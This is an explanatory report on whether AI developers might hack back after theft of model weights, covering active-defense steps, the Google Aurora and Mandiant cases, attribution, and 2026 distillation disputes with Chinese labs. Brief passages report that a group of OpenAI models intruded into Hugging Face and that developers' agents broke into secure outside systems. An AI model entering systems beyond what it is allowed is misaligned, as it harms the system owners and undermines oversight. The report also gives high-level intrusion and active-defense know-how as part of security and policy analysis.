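# Hack-back by private AI developers and the risk of escalation between states

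## What is hack-back, and why might an AI developer attempt it?

Hack-back means entering or altering another party's computers without permission in response to an intrusion. For example, a bank hacks back if it traces stolen customer records to a server abroad, breaks into that server and wipes it. Hack-back is among the more aggressive forms of active cyber defense, which includes measures beyond passive protection such as firewalls and passwords. Many of those measures operate only within the defender's own network. US law bans unauthorized access to other people's computers, with no general exception for victims, so companies that hack back have good reason to keep quiet about it.

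Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Their most valuable asset is the file that stores a trained model's weights, which foreign governments have reasons to want. If a company abroad stole that file and the developer hacked in to retrieve it, the developer would be entering networks under another state's jurisdiction. Officials there would have to judge, possibly wrongly, whether the intruder was a private company acting on its own or the US government.

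### What a thief of model weights gets

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as "billions of numerical parameters", and the largest models now have trillions. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to Moonshot's documentation, as cited in HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

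The size of a model file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A byte is eight bits, so a thief has to move 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter would take about 6 hours 13 minutes. A ten-gigabit link would cut the one-terabyte copy to about 13 minutes, while a thief who wanted to avoid a noticeable spike in traffic could send it at 10 megabits a second and finish in a little over nine days. These figures ignore overhead and interruptions. Unless the thief goes slowly, the copy will probably be complete before the victim's executives and lawyers can meet.

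A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, which runs as well as before, and its customers may notice nothing. But it has lost exclusivity. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that a competitor can reuse stolen weights, train them further or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost. Recovering one copy does not restore exclusivity, because every copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Theft of chips or money can be easier to undo. Stolen chips can be used in only one place at a time, and the loss ends if the police recover them. A bank can sometimes freeze a fraudulent transfer and reverse it.

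The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but someone with the weights on their own hardware can bypass the safeguards, as CBS News explains about models with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes similar dangers from stolen weights, "potentially without any of the mitigations".

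Pursuing stolen weights is conceivable because they are a file, which someone can look for and delete. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a discrete file that a company can keep on guarded servers, with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Even a perfect deletion would not fully undo the theft, because access to weights can also reveal some of those techniques, and the thief's engineers would keep whatever they had learned. The file also doesn't stay on a few guarded servers for long. *CloakLM* points out that serving customers spreads the same unchanged file across rented chips and shared data centers in many places.

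### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed and publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. His request suggests that this information is not public. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, adds that few cases of such theft are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained loudly about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, but distillation copies a model's capabilities without taking its weights.

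Outsiders have come fairly close in other ways. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. It also says that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, though this is far short of having the model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI experts in its study consistently described state actors as actively targeting US AI capabilities, but it doesn't list incidents.

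The lack of confirmed cases offers little comfort. A careful thief leaves the original weights in place, so the victim may never know, and a victim that does know has commercial reasons to say nothing. The defenses are also weaker than the value of the weights would seem to warrant. In 2024 the US policy research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work and set the terms that the field still uses. A summary under the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and five levels of security against increasingly skilled attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places today's frontier developers at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not a capable state. That placement is one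 newsletter's judgment. Work on the top level began only recently. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Some of the necessary measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years.

### A theft to follow

Suppose intruders use an engineer's stolen password to enter a US developer's network and find the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model. They start copying the weights at 1:00 a.m. and finish at about 3:15 a.m. The copy goes first to a staging server, an intermediate computer through which an intruder moves stolen data, in a neutral country. The server belongs to a small business that is unaware of the transfer. From there the weights go to an AI company in a rival state. If the staging server forwards the data as it arrives, the company has the full copy moments after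 the intruders finish copying.

The developer's security team notices the theft in the morning. It knows only that about a terabyte of data left the network for a staging server, whose address it can see. It does not know that the rival company is involved, let alone whether that company ordered the theft, bought the file from criminals or received it from an intelligence service.

### Five steps of active defense

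The team could respond in five ways, which reach further and further into computers that belong to someone else.

1. Decoys and tracing on its own network. Staff can plant fake weight files and fake passwords that no honest employee has reason to touch, record all traffic in and out, and work back through the logs. An essay from Aspen Digital on the legality of hack-back adds "dye packets", which encrypt data automatically when an intruder takes it. In the theft above, tracing could show how the intruders got in, how much of the file they took and where they first sent it. A decoy planted in time might have sent them home with a terabyte of junk. After an intrusion in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did its detective work at this level, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a forensic analysis that the company ran on its own infrastructure.

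2. A beacon hidden in a file. When someone opens the file on the thief's machine, the beacon sends a short message home with that machine's network address. This could carry the team past the staging server without anyone entering it, and give the first hint of the rival company. It could easily fail, though. A file that contains only numbers runs nothing when a program loads it, so the beacon would have to sit in a document or a piece of software that the intruders took along with the weights. A machine with no internet connection reports nothing, and the address that comes back may belong to yet another relay.

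3. Entering the staging server. Its logs may show where the weights went next, and a copy may still be sitting there. The same logs might be available from the owner or the local police, more slowly, and speed is the main attraction of going in uninvited. But the developer would now be inside a stranger's computer, in a country that had no part in the theft. That would be the usual situation, since hackers often work through commercial cloud services and hijacked home routers whose owners know nothing about it.

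4. Covertly searching the rival company's network. From inside, the team could confirm that the company has the weights, count the copies, see whether engineers are already running the model, and perhaps learn who ordered the theft. Since nobody outside knows where the copies are, the search would have to be wide as well as secret. It would pass over a great deal that has nothing to do with the theft.

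5. Deleting or corrupting the copies. Only here does the thief lose anything. Deletion is easy to notice; a subtler team could alter some of the numbers so that the model answers badly, and hope that nobody compares the file with a backup.

The fifth step is difficult because weights are easy to copy. Suppose the searchers have a 90 percent chance of finding any given copy, and each search is independent of the others. With five copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. One more copy on a disconnected drive would bring that chance close to zero. A company that has acquired stolen weights will presumably make a backup, so the most intrusive step would probably fail at its purpose unless the team arrived within hours, though it could still delay the thief.

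The "booby trap" doesn't fit on a single step of the ladder. Aspen Digital describes it as code that wipes the memory of the computer of whoever took the data. A developer would plant it in its own systems, like the decoy at step 1, but it would do the damage of step 5, and nobody would first check whose computer it was wiping.

### Where hack-back begins

*Self-Help in Cyberspace* (Hoffman and Levite, 2019) observes that, in practice, the line between legitimate and illegitimate self-defense online is the edge of the defender's own network. Step 1 stays inside that network. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are plainly hack-back.

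People disagree about beacons. Hoffman and Levite think beacons ought to be uncontroversial and would reserve caution for booby traps. Aspen Digital, which uses "hack back" loosely for the whole spectrum, puts beacons among the tactics that are probably off limits for a company acting alone, because they watch the attacker beyond the victim's own systems. Part of the disagreement may arise because the essay groups beacons with keyloggers, which record what someone types, and with tools that capture the screen. If hack-back means entering or altering another party's computers, a keylogger qualifies, but a beacon that only reports an address falls just short.

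The line matters because crossing it may lead to escalation, which is a response more severe than the act that prompted it, or of a graver kind, such as force in answer to hacking. The five steps differ greatly by this measure. The thieves entered a network and copied something, so a developer that enters a network and looks around has responded roughly in kind. A developer that deletes files has answered copying with destruction, and would have escalated before the rival state had done anything. The developer would not see it that way, and Aspen Digital warns of a cycle in which each side retaliates in the belief that it is defending itself. How the rival's government would interpret each step is a separate and harder question.

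### Why a developer might try it anyway

An AI developer might attempt hack-back, first, because it has no one else to do it. In a July 2026 agenda, one of the most recent broad assessments of AI security, Gekker and colleagues find no clear commitment by the US government to protect privately owned model weights, and no declared consequence for stealing them. The experts they convened ranked a national strategy for deterring such attacks first in importance. Gekker and colleagues also list model theft among the incidents that "lack clear detection, attribution, or remediation pathways". Companies in other industries have felt the same lack of protection for years. Hoffman and Levite quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, as saying that no cyber cavalry is coming.

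A developer that hopes to delete stolen weights also has reason to act first and ask for permission afterwards, because every hour gives the thief a chance to make another copy. Developers may also have the means to do it. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents broke into secure outside systems. The argument that the threat of retaliation deters theft seems weak for weights, because a state that wants a model badly enough to rob a frontier developer will probably accept some risk to its servers.

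However, Hoffman and Levite think that most corporations are deterred not only by the law but also by doubts that hacking back works and fears about liability and reputation. A developer would also be duplicating work that the US government may do better. Gekker and colleagues say that the government usually identifies who was behind a major cyber operation, and that producing proof it can show in public is harder. If so, much of what steps 3 and 4 could reveal about the culprit may be available without the company breaking in.

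A company that hacks back may also pursue the wrong party. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. According to DW, Hugging Face's co-founder said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. A less informed victim might have blamed a foreign state and attacked its networks.

A limited search found no published plan by any frontier AI developer for pursuing stolen weights into other people's networks. This is weak evidence of what a company would do after a theft, because a company that intended to hack back would have good reason not to announce it. The responses that Gekker and colleagues suggest for AI providers, such as cutting off access or rolling a model back to an earlier version, all take place on the provider's own systems and would not affect a copy in a foreign data center. Hoffman and Levite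 found no public data on how often companies of any kind practice active defense. They did see growing signs that security firms were already selling it, including its most reckless forms, in a global market that many governments lack the means or the will to police.

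## What did Google do after the 2010 Operation Aurora intrusion, and what have companies done since?

The best-known case of a technology company pursuing intruders into a computer abroad is Google's. In December 2009 Google found hackers in its network, part of a wave of break-ins that the security industry calls Operation Aurora. Newspapers soon reported that its engineers had gained access to a machine in Taiwan that the hackers were using. That is step 3 of the five steps of active defense, entering the staging server. But Google never officially described the episode, so anyone who cites it as a precedent needs to distinguish the company's own account from press reports.

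### What Google confirmed

Google gave its official account in *A new approach to China* (2010), a January 12 blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that in mid-December Google had detected a sophisticated attack "originating from China", and that the attackers had stolen unspecified intellectual property. Similar attacks had hit at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a primary goal was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had failed. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they could see subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the text of any email.

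Drummond added that outsiders had routinely been reading the accounts of dozens of other campaigners for human rights in China. He attributed this to phishing or malware on the users' own computers, not to a breach at Google. He said Google was working with the US authorities, but did not mention Taiwan or entering anyone else's computer.

### What reporters heard

Two days later, David Sanger and John Markoff gave a fuller account in The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010). When engineers began to suspect that Chinese intruders were breaking into Gmail accounts, Google started a "secret counteroffensive" and gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it thought was the source. On that computer, the engineers saw evidence of attacks on Google and other companies, including Adobe and Northrop Grumman. A government consultant who had spoken with the investigators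 put the number of other companies at 33 or more. According to the article, Google alerted US intelligence and law enforcement only after this, and they helped it gather evidence that the masterminds were on the Chinese mainland.

The article is better evidence than rumor because the reporters interviewed Google engineers, who discussed the Taiwan operation and its limits. It also fits the official account, because access to a machine that the attackers had used against many companies would help explain how Google knew of at least twenty other victims. But the reporters do not explain how the engineers got in. If the computer's owner or the company hosting it gave them permission, this was not hack-back. The reporters' words "counteroffensive" and "taking over the Taiwan server" suggest that neither gave permission.

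Other details of the intrusion are less well sourced. The Register's *'Chinese' hack nabbed single-sign-on source* (April 2010) relayed a New York Times report, citing one person with direct knowledge of the investigation, that the hackers had taken source code for Gaia, the system millions of users rely on to sign in to Google's services. The hackers reportedly got in after an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, users' passwords stayed safe. Index on Censorship reported that Google declined to comment.

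The Times called Gaia, Google's sign-in system, one of the company's crown jewels, a phrase RAND later applied to model weights. Google could change the system after the theft, and Drummond wrote that the company had already improved its infrastructure. Each change makes the stolen code a poorer guide to the real system, whereas stolen model weights keep working whatever the developer does.

Accounts also differ on how Google found the intruders and what they wanted. The Washington Times (2010) credited the discovery to a Chinese activist in New York, who told Google that an unknown user, later traced to Taiwan, was in his email. Drummond said that a primary goal was to access the activists' accounts, but two days later The New York Times reported that Google's investigators could not determine the goal. Years later, according to Datamation's summary in *China's Aurora attack was really a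 counterespionage effort*, current and former US officials told The Washington Post that the hackers had reached a database of US surveillance targets and were apparently trying to learn which Chinese agents the Americans were watching.

Google had apparently looked inside the staging server and still could not say for certain what the intruders were after or who had sent them. A Google executive told The New York Times that it took only seconds to see that the attacks really came from mainland China, but the engineers conceded that even the Taiwan operation had not produced airtight evidence that the Chinese government was behind them. The operation apparently did produce a list of other victims. Similarly, an AI developer whose weights were stolen might learn the next address the file went to but have no proof of who ordered the theft.

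### How the two governments reacted

Google's public response was commercial. Drummond announced that the company would stop censoring its Chinese search results and might have to close its Chinese offices. It had censored the results since 2006 as a condition of operating in China. International Business Times' *U.S. and Google take hard line on China Web censorship* reported that Google had contacted the State Department before the announcement and that, when asked, the company said it did not specifically know whether the Chinese government was behind the attacks. On the day of the announcement, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said Google's allegations raised "very serious concerns" and asked Beijing for an explanation, according to Nextgov's *Clinton queries China about Google's cyberattack allegations* (2010).

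Both governments at first tried to keep their distance from the dispute. Alec Ross, an aide to Clinton, told reporters that the State Department "is not the foreign policy arm of Google", Space Daily reported. China's vice foreign minister, He Yafei, said that the dispute had nothing to do with relations between the two countries, according to RFE/RL. Then, in a speech on internet freedom on January 21, Clinton called for a thorough Chinese investigation and said that those who carry out cyberattacks should face consequences. The next day Beijing denounced her criticism as false and damaging to ties. Several newspapers controlled by the Communist Party called Google a tool of the US government, as Global Issues' *U.S.: Clinton Criticises China over Internet Censorship* (2010) reported.

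Over the following weeks Chinese officials rejected the hacking charge more and more directly. Xinhua's *Accusation of Chinese government's participation in cyber attack "groundless": ministry* (2010) reported the industry ministry's statement that claims of government involvement were meant to denigrate China. In March a vice minister complained that Google had never filed a report with his ministry, and offered to punish the culprits severely if it supplied evidence, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China to punish hackers, says no Google complaint* (2010). On March 22 Google (2010) announced that it had stopped censoring search results and was redirecting its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The move angered Beijing. Google kept its research staff and a sales team in China.

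Neither the United States nor Taiwan is known to have prosecuted Google over the Taiwan computer, and China is not known to have protested about it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, would be the obvious basis for a US case. Prosecutors may have chosen not to pursue a company that had just given them useful evidence, or the access may have been lawful for some reason that never became public.

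### What one case can show

At most, the Google case shows that a large US company could enter a foreign computer, share what it found with its government, have the story appear in a national newspaper and suffer no visible legal penalty. Beijing, or at least its newspapers, treated Google as an instrument of Washington, but they were reacting to the company's public accusation, its refusal to censor and a speech by the US secretary of state. Nobody can say whether Google's entry into the Taiwan computer added to that reaction, or by how much.

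The Google case is also a mild example of hack-back. Beijing claims Taiwan but does not govern it, so Google's engineers were presumably not in a network that Chinese officials ran or protected. They reportedly looked around but did not delete anything or follow the intruders to the mainland. An AI developer that wanted its weights back would have to do both, at steps 4 and 5, and the Google case offers no evidence of how a state would respond to those steps.

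Few comparable cases are known. Soesanto (2021), in *Hacking Back unpacked*, calls the history of hacking back "fragmented", and the known cases are unlikely to be typical because companies have good reason to keep quiet. Google's case is public because the company was confident and its engineers chose to talk about it.

### Did Mandiant watch Chinese hackers through their own cameras?

Another well-known hack-back may never have happened. In 2013 Mandiant, a US security firm that Google now owns, published a report that tied a hacking group called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese military. Sanger, who had co-written the Taiwan story, gave an account of how the firm got some of its evidence in his 2018 book *The Perfect Weapon*. He wrote that when Mandiant's investigators caught the group breaking into a client's network, they "reached back through the network to activate the cameras on the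 hackers' own laptops". CyberScoop's *FireEye denies ‘hack back’ claims detailed in new book* quotes the passage, along with Sanger's memory of sitting beside the team and seeing hackers in leather jackets or undershirts. If this is accurate, a private company secretly switched on cameras in computers used by a foreign army, a much bolder act than reading files on a server in Taiwan.

FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, flatly denied within a week of the book's publication that Mandiant had hacked back. According to SecurityWeek's *FireEye Denies Hacking Back Against Chinese Cyberspies*, the company said Sanger had seen recordings of the hackers interacting with the servers that controlled their malware. Mandiant had made the recordings by monitoring networks with its clients' consent, and someone looking over an investigator's shoulder could mistake them for a live view. That would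 be step 1, a defender recording what passes through a network it has permission to watch. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at the firm, backed the denial and wrote that in six years there he had never heard anyone discuss hack-back operations.

Sanger told CyberScoop that this had not been his understanding at the time, but that passive monitoring was a reasonable explanation of how Mandiant had linked the hacks to particular people. It doesn't explain the clothes, since a recording of someone's remote session shows what they do on the screen and not what they are wearing, and FireEye had not addressed the point when SecurityWeek wrote. Still, Sanger is the only outside witness and has accepted that he may have misunderstood what he saw, so the claim about the cameras is weak evidence. He also contributed to both stories, so they are not independent evidence of how common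 hack-back is. CyberScoop did find industry insiders who were not surprised by the claim, and it describes rumors of the practice as common.

### Court orders instead of break-ins

Meanwhile, companies had developed a lawful way to go after hackers, and Microsoft did much to establish it with its campaigns against botnets. A botnet is a large group of infected computers that a criminal controls through servers. The infected computers usually find those servers through domain names, and ordinary businesses register the names and house the servers. Microsoft can therefore go through the courts instead of breaking into anything. It sues the operators, often without knowing who they are, and asks a judge to order the businesses to hand over the servers or redirect the domains. The infected computers then connect to a machine that Microsoft controls, known as a sinkhole, and the criminals can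 no longer reach them.

Microsoft used this approach in 2011 against Rustock, a botnet that sent enormous amounts of spam, and in 2013 against Citadel, which stole banking passwords. A judge had authorized the Citadel seizure, making it lawful, but the seized domains included some that independent security researchers had already taken over and were using to monitor infected machines.

Going to court is safer for relations between states, because the company acts openly and a foreign government can read exactly what the order covers. The main weakness is jurisdiction, since a US judge can compel an American registrar to redirect a domain but can't make an AI company in a rival state open its data center. The court process may also be too slow to catch stolen weights before they spread.

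### Google's disruption unit

In August 2025 Google announced that it was setting up a unit to disrupt hacking operations. Sandra Joyce, who runs its threat intelligence group, said that the company wanted "legal and ethical disruption", according to CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’*. She launched the unit at a security conference in San Francisco in March 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026), the unit plans to get court orders against web infrastructure that hackers use, take that infrastructure down, expose hacking groups publicly and improve Google's products so that the same methods stop working. It will also work beyond Google's own systems, with help from partners.

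Google said the unit would not hack into the networks of foreign governments or companies, and Joyce said it was not a "hacking back" initiative. CyberScoop uses that term for attempts to destroy an attacker's systems, a definition that would exclude even Google's reported entry into the Taiwan computer. Google's 2026 commitment is stricter because it rules out breaking in at all. It also matched White House policy. Earlier that month Sean Cairncross, the administration's senior cyber official, had said he did not want companies hacking on the government's behalf. Uren (2025), in *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*, nevertheless saw the unit as a sensible step toward private hacking with government approval.

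A month before the launch, Google disrupted a spying campaign without breaking into the attackers' systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes how a group with suspected links to China hit 53 victims in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and government bodies. The group controlled its malware through Google Sheets. An infected computer repeatedly checked the first cell of a spreadsheet for a command, carried it out and wrote the result back, so the traffic looked like ordinary office work. Because the spreadsheets were on Google's servers, Google could close the accounts itself. Working with partners, it also disabled the group's other known infrastructure, redirected its domains to sinkholes and notified the victims.

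Google expects the group to work hard to rebuild, and closing accounts does not recover what spies have already taken. A developer could use the same method against someone who stole model weights only if the stolen copy passed through or ended up on a cloud service whose owner was willing to help. It would not work against a rival company that runs the model on its own chips, because there would be no account to close.

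## What happens when a company publicly names a foreign state as the hacker?

Public attribution means openly naming the person, group or state that a company believes is behind an intrusion. A company can do this without entering anyone else's computer, and Google's disruption unit plans to expose hacking groups this way. Public attribution has no legal force, and separate rules determine when hacking is treated as a state's own act. But governments resent it, and a developer whose model weights had been stolen would probably consider it before anything riskier.

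### How investigators identify an intruder

Investigators seldom have one decisive piece of evidence. They usually start with infrastructure, meaning the addresses, domain names and rented servers that the intruders used. If the same server turns up in two break-ins, the same people may be behind both. Investigators also look at the intruders' tools. Malware that only one group has ever used points to that group, but a program that anyone can download is almost no help. The hours when the intruders are active narrow down the region. Someone in Shanghai who works from nine to five is active from 1:00 to 9:00 a.m. in London in winter, but so is someone in Singapore or Perth, and a careful hacker can work nights.

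Operators' mistakes are often the most useful evidence of who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who harvested passwords with ten rented servers and exposed the address of a staging server. Anthropic's investigators also linked a spying operation to Russia, partly because one operator spoke Russian and partly because the methods and targets, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers, fitted Russian state espionage.

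Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that a certain group is responsible, which is odds of 1 to 9. A clue that is six times as likely if that group did it as if it didn't raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 percent. A second such clue raises them to 36 to 9, or 80 percent, and a third to 216 to 9, or 96 percent. But if all three clues come from one rented server that another group could also have used, they count for little more than one clue, and the probability should stay near 40 percent. Intruders can also plant clues to frame someone else.

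Analysts usually state their conclusion with low, moderate or high confidence, a scale that intelligence agencies also use. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Firms also hedge with phrases such as "suspected" and "consistent with". Readers should check which claim the grade applies to, since a firm may be very confident about which city an attack came from but much less sure who ordered it.

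Analysts used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic's investigators now say sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI lets one person run a campaign that recently needed a skilled team. In July 2026, Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer of an attack because of its sophistication, and happened to be right.

### Mandiant accuses a Chinese military unit

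The best-known public attribution by a company is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays in its victims' networks for a long time. Mandiant claimed that the group it called APT1 was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013), the firm's announcement, dated the group's economic espionage back to 2006 and counted 141 victims. Mandiant also released 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and file fingerprints, which other defenders could compare with their own records.

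Mandiant had been more cautious three years before the report. According to a passage of the report that appears in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*, the firm's position then was that the Chinese government might authorize such hacking but that there was no way to determine how far it was involved. After hundreds of investigations, Mandiant concluded that the groups operated mainly from China and that the government knew about them, and for APT1 it went further and named the unit.

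That last step was partly an argument by elimination. According to Dice's *Hacker Group Connected to Chinese Military* (2013), Mandiant based its claim on the "totality of the evidence" and left open one "unlikely" alternative, that a secret organization of Chinese speakers was running a huge spying campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Mandiant had traced the hacking only as far as the unit's neighborhood, and it inferred that the unit itself was responsible.

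A critic at the Internet Governance Project objected to exactly this inference. He accepted that the spying came from the Pudong district of Shanghai, that an organized unit was at work there, and that it could hardly operate without at least tacit approval from the government. But he was not yet convinced that it was Unit 61398, because China, like the United States, has a military-industrial complex. A contractor near the base could have left similar traces. Beijing rejected the whole report as "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*

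### How much did the report change?

In May 2014 a US grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking American companies and a labor union. China denied the charges and suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber issues. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Mandiant's role in these events is easy to overstate.

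The link to the indictments is the stronger one. Mandiant had profiled an operator who called himself UglyGorilla, and the prosecutors charged an officer who they said used that name. But they needed their own evidence about particular victims, and the charges came 15 months after the report. The government also already knew about the group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Byzantine Candor, a codename US officials had used years earlier, among the group's other names. The report may have mattered most because it made the accusation public, which let officials discuss it without revealing what their own agencies had collected.

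The link between Mandiant's 2013 report and the 2015 agreement is weak. The agreement came 31 months after the report, and from June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying gave Beijing a ready answer to any US complaint. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and by the end of that summer US newspapers were reporting that officials planned to use it against Chinese companies. That threat, coming just before a state visit, is a more plausible cause of a concession than the report. Mandiant's report probably helped put commercial hacking on the agenda, but Mandiant, unlike the US government, had no means of applying pressure.

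### AI developers make their own accusations

AI developers now name foreign hackers too, and their evidence comes from inside their own products. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a spying operation by "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labeled GTG-1002. The spies had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, so the company could investigate without leaving its own service. In September 2026 Anthropic called what seems to be the same operation a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, without explaining whether its confidence had fallen or its wording was just looser.

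The September 2026 report also accused seven laboratories in China of illicit distillation, meaning that they had covertly collected Claude's answers on an industrial scale to train their own models. Anthropic said it had attributed campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence", and it published counts of exchanges for five of them. An exchange is one request to the model and its reply. The daily averages below treat May to July as 92 full days.

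| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

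Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and the operators turned the transcripts into training data. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* had covered an earlier accusation that Alibaba carried out 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

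Anthropic has one advantage over Mandiant because it can read what the suspects typed. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, and those questions contained details that help to show where they came from. But the laboratories reach Claude through shared proxy services that resell access. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone proves little about who is behind a request.

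Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic holds the logs, and it hasn't published lists of technical indicators for its distillation cases, though it did for some of its hacking cases. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Mandiant had a commercial interest in its report too, since fear of Chinese hackers brought it business, but it wasn't accusing rivals.

The September accusations were also narrower than Mandiant's. Anthropic accused named companies of distillation but did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, although Anthropic also complains of fake accounts and stolen credentials.

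### The US agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on distillation. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used 18 US models.

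The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, this means that Beijing likely knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. Mandiant made a similar general judgment in 2013. A government with the NSA's resources would presumably have accused Beijing of directing the campaigns if it had solid evidence that it was willing to show.

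Two sources that agree are less convincing if they draw on the same evidence. The advisory may rest partly on the developers' own logs, since Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Intelligence may also pass from the government to developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the White House planned to share intelligence on these campaigns with AI companies. Reuters offers more independent support for the claim that distillation is widespread in China, though not for the claims about fraud. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese firms and universities openly describing the use of American models as teachers.

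The agencies also recommended that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. A model trained on those answers would be worse, so the effect would resemble the sabotage at step 5 of active defense, but the developer would change only what its own servers send out. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way to know.

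### Beijing's replies

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would "surely take resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

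The ministry threatened countermeasures only if the US acted, not in response to the accusation alone. It had followed the same pattern in July. After US officials began to talk about investigating and sanctioning Chinese AI companies, the ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

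Chinese officials were milder in private. Reuters reported that they discussed distillation with US officials in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

After these accusations, the US State Department imposed sanctions on October 19 on five Chinese companies with ties to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that, in the same statement, the ministry condemned a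 US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, but also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI.

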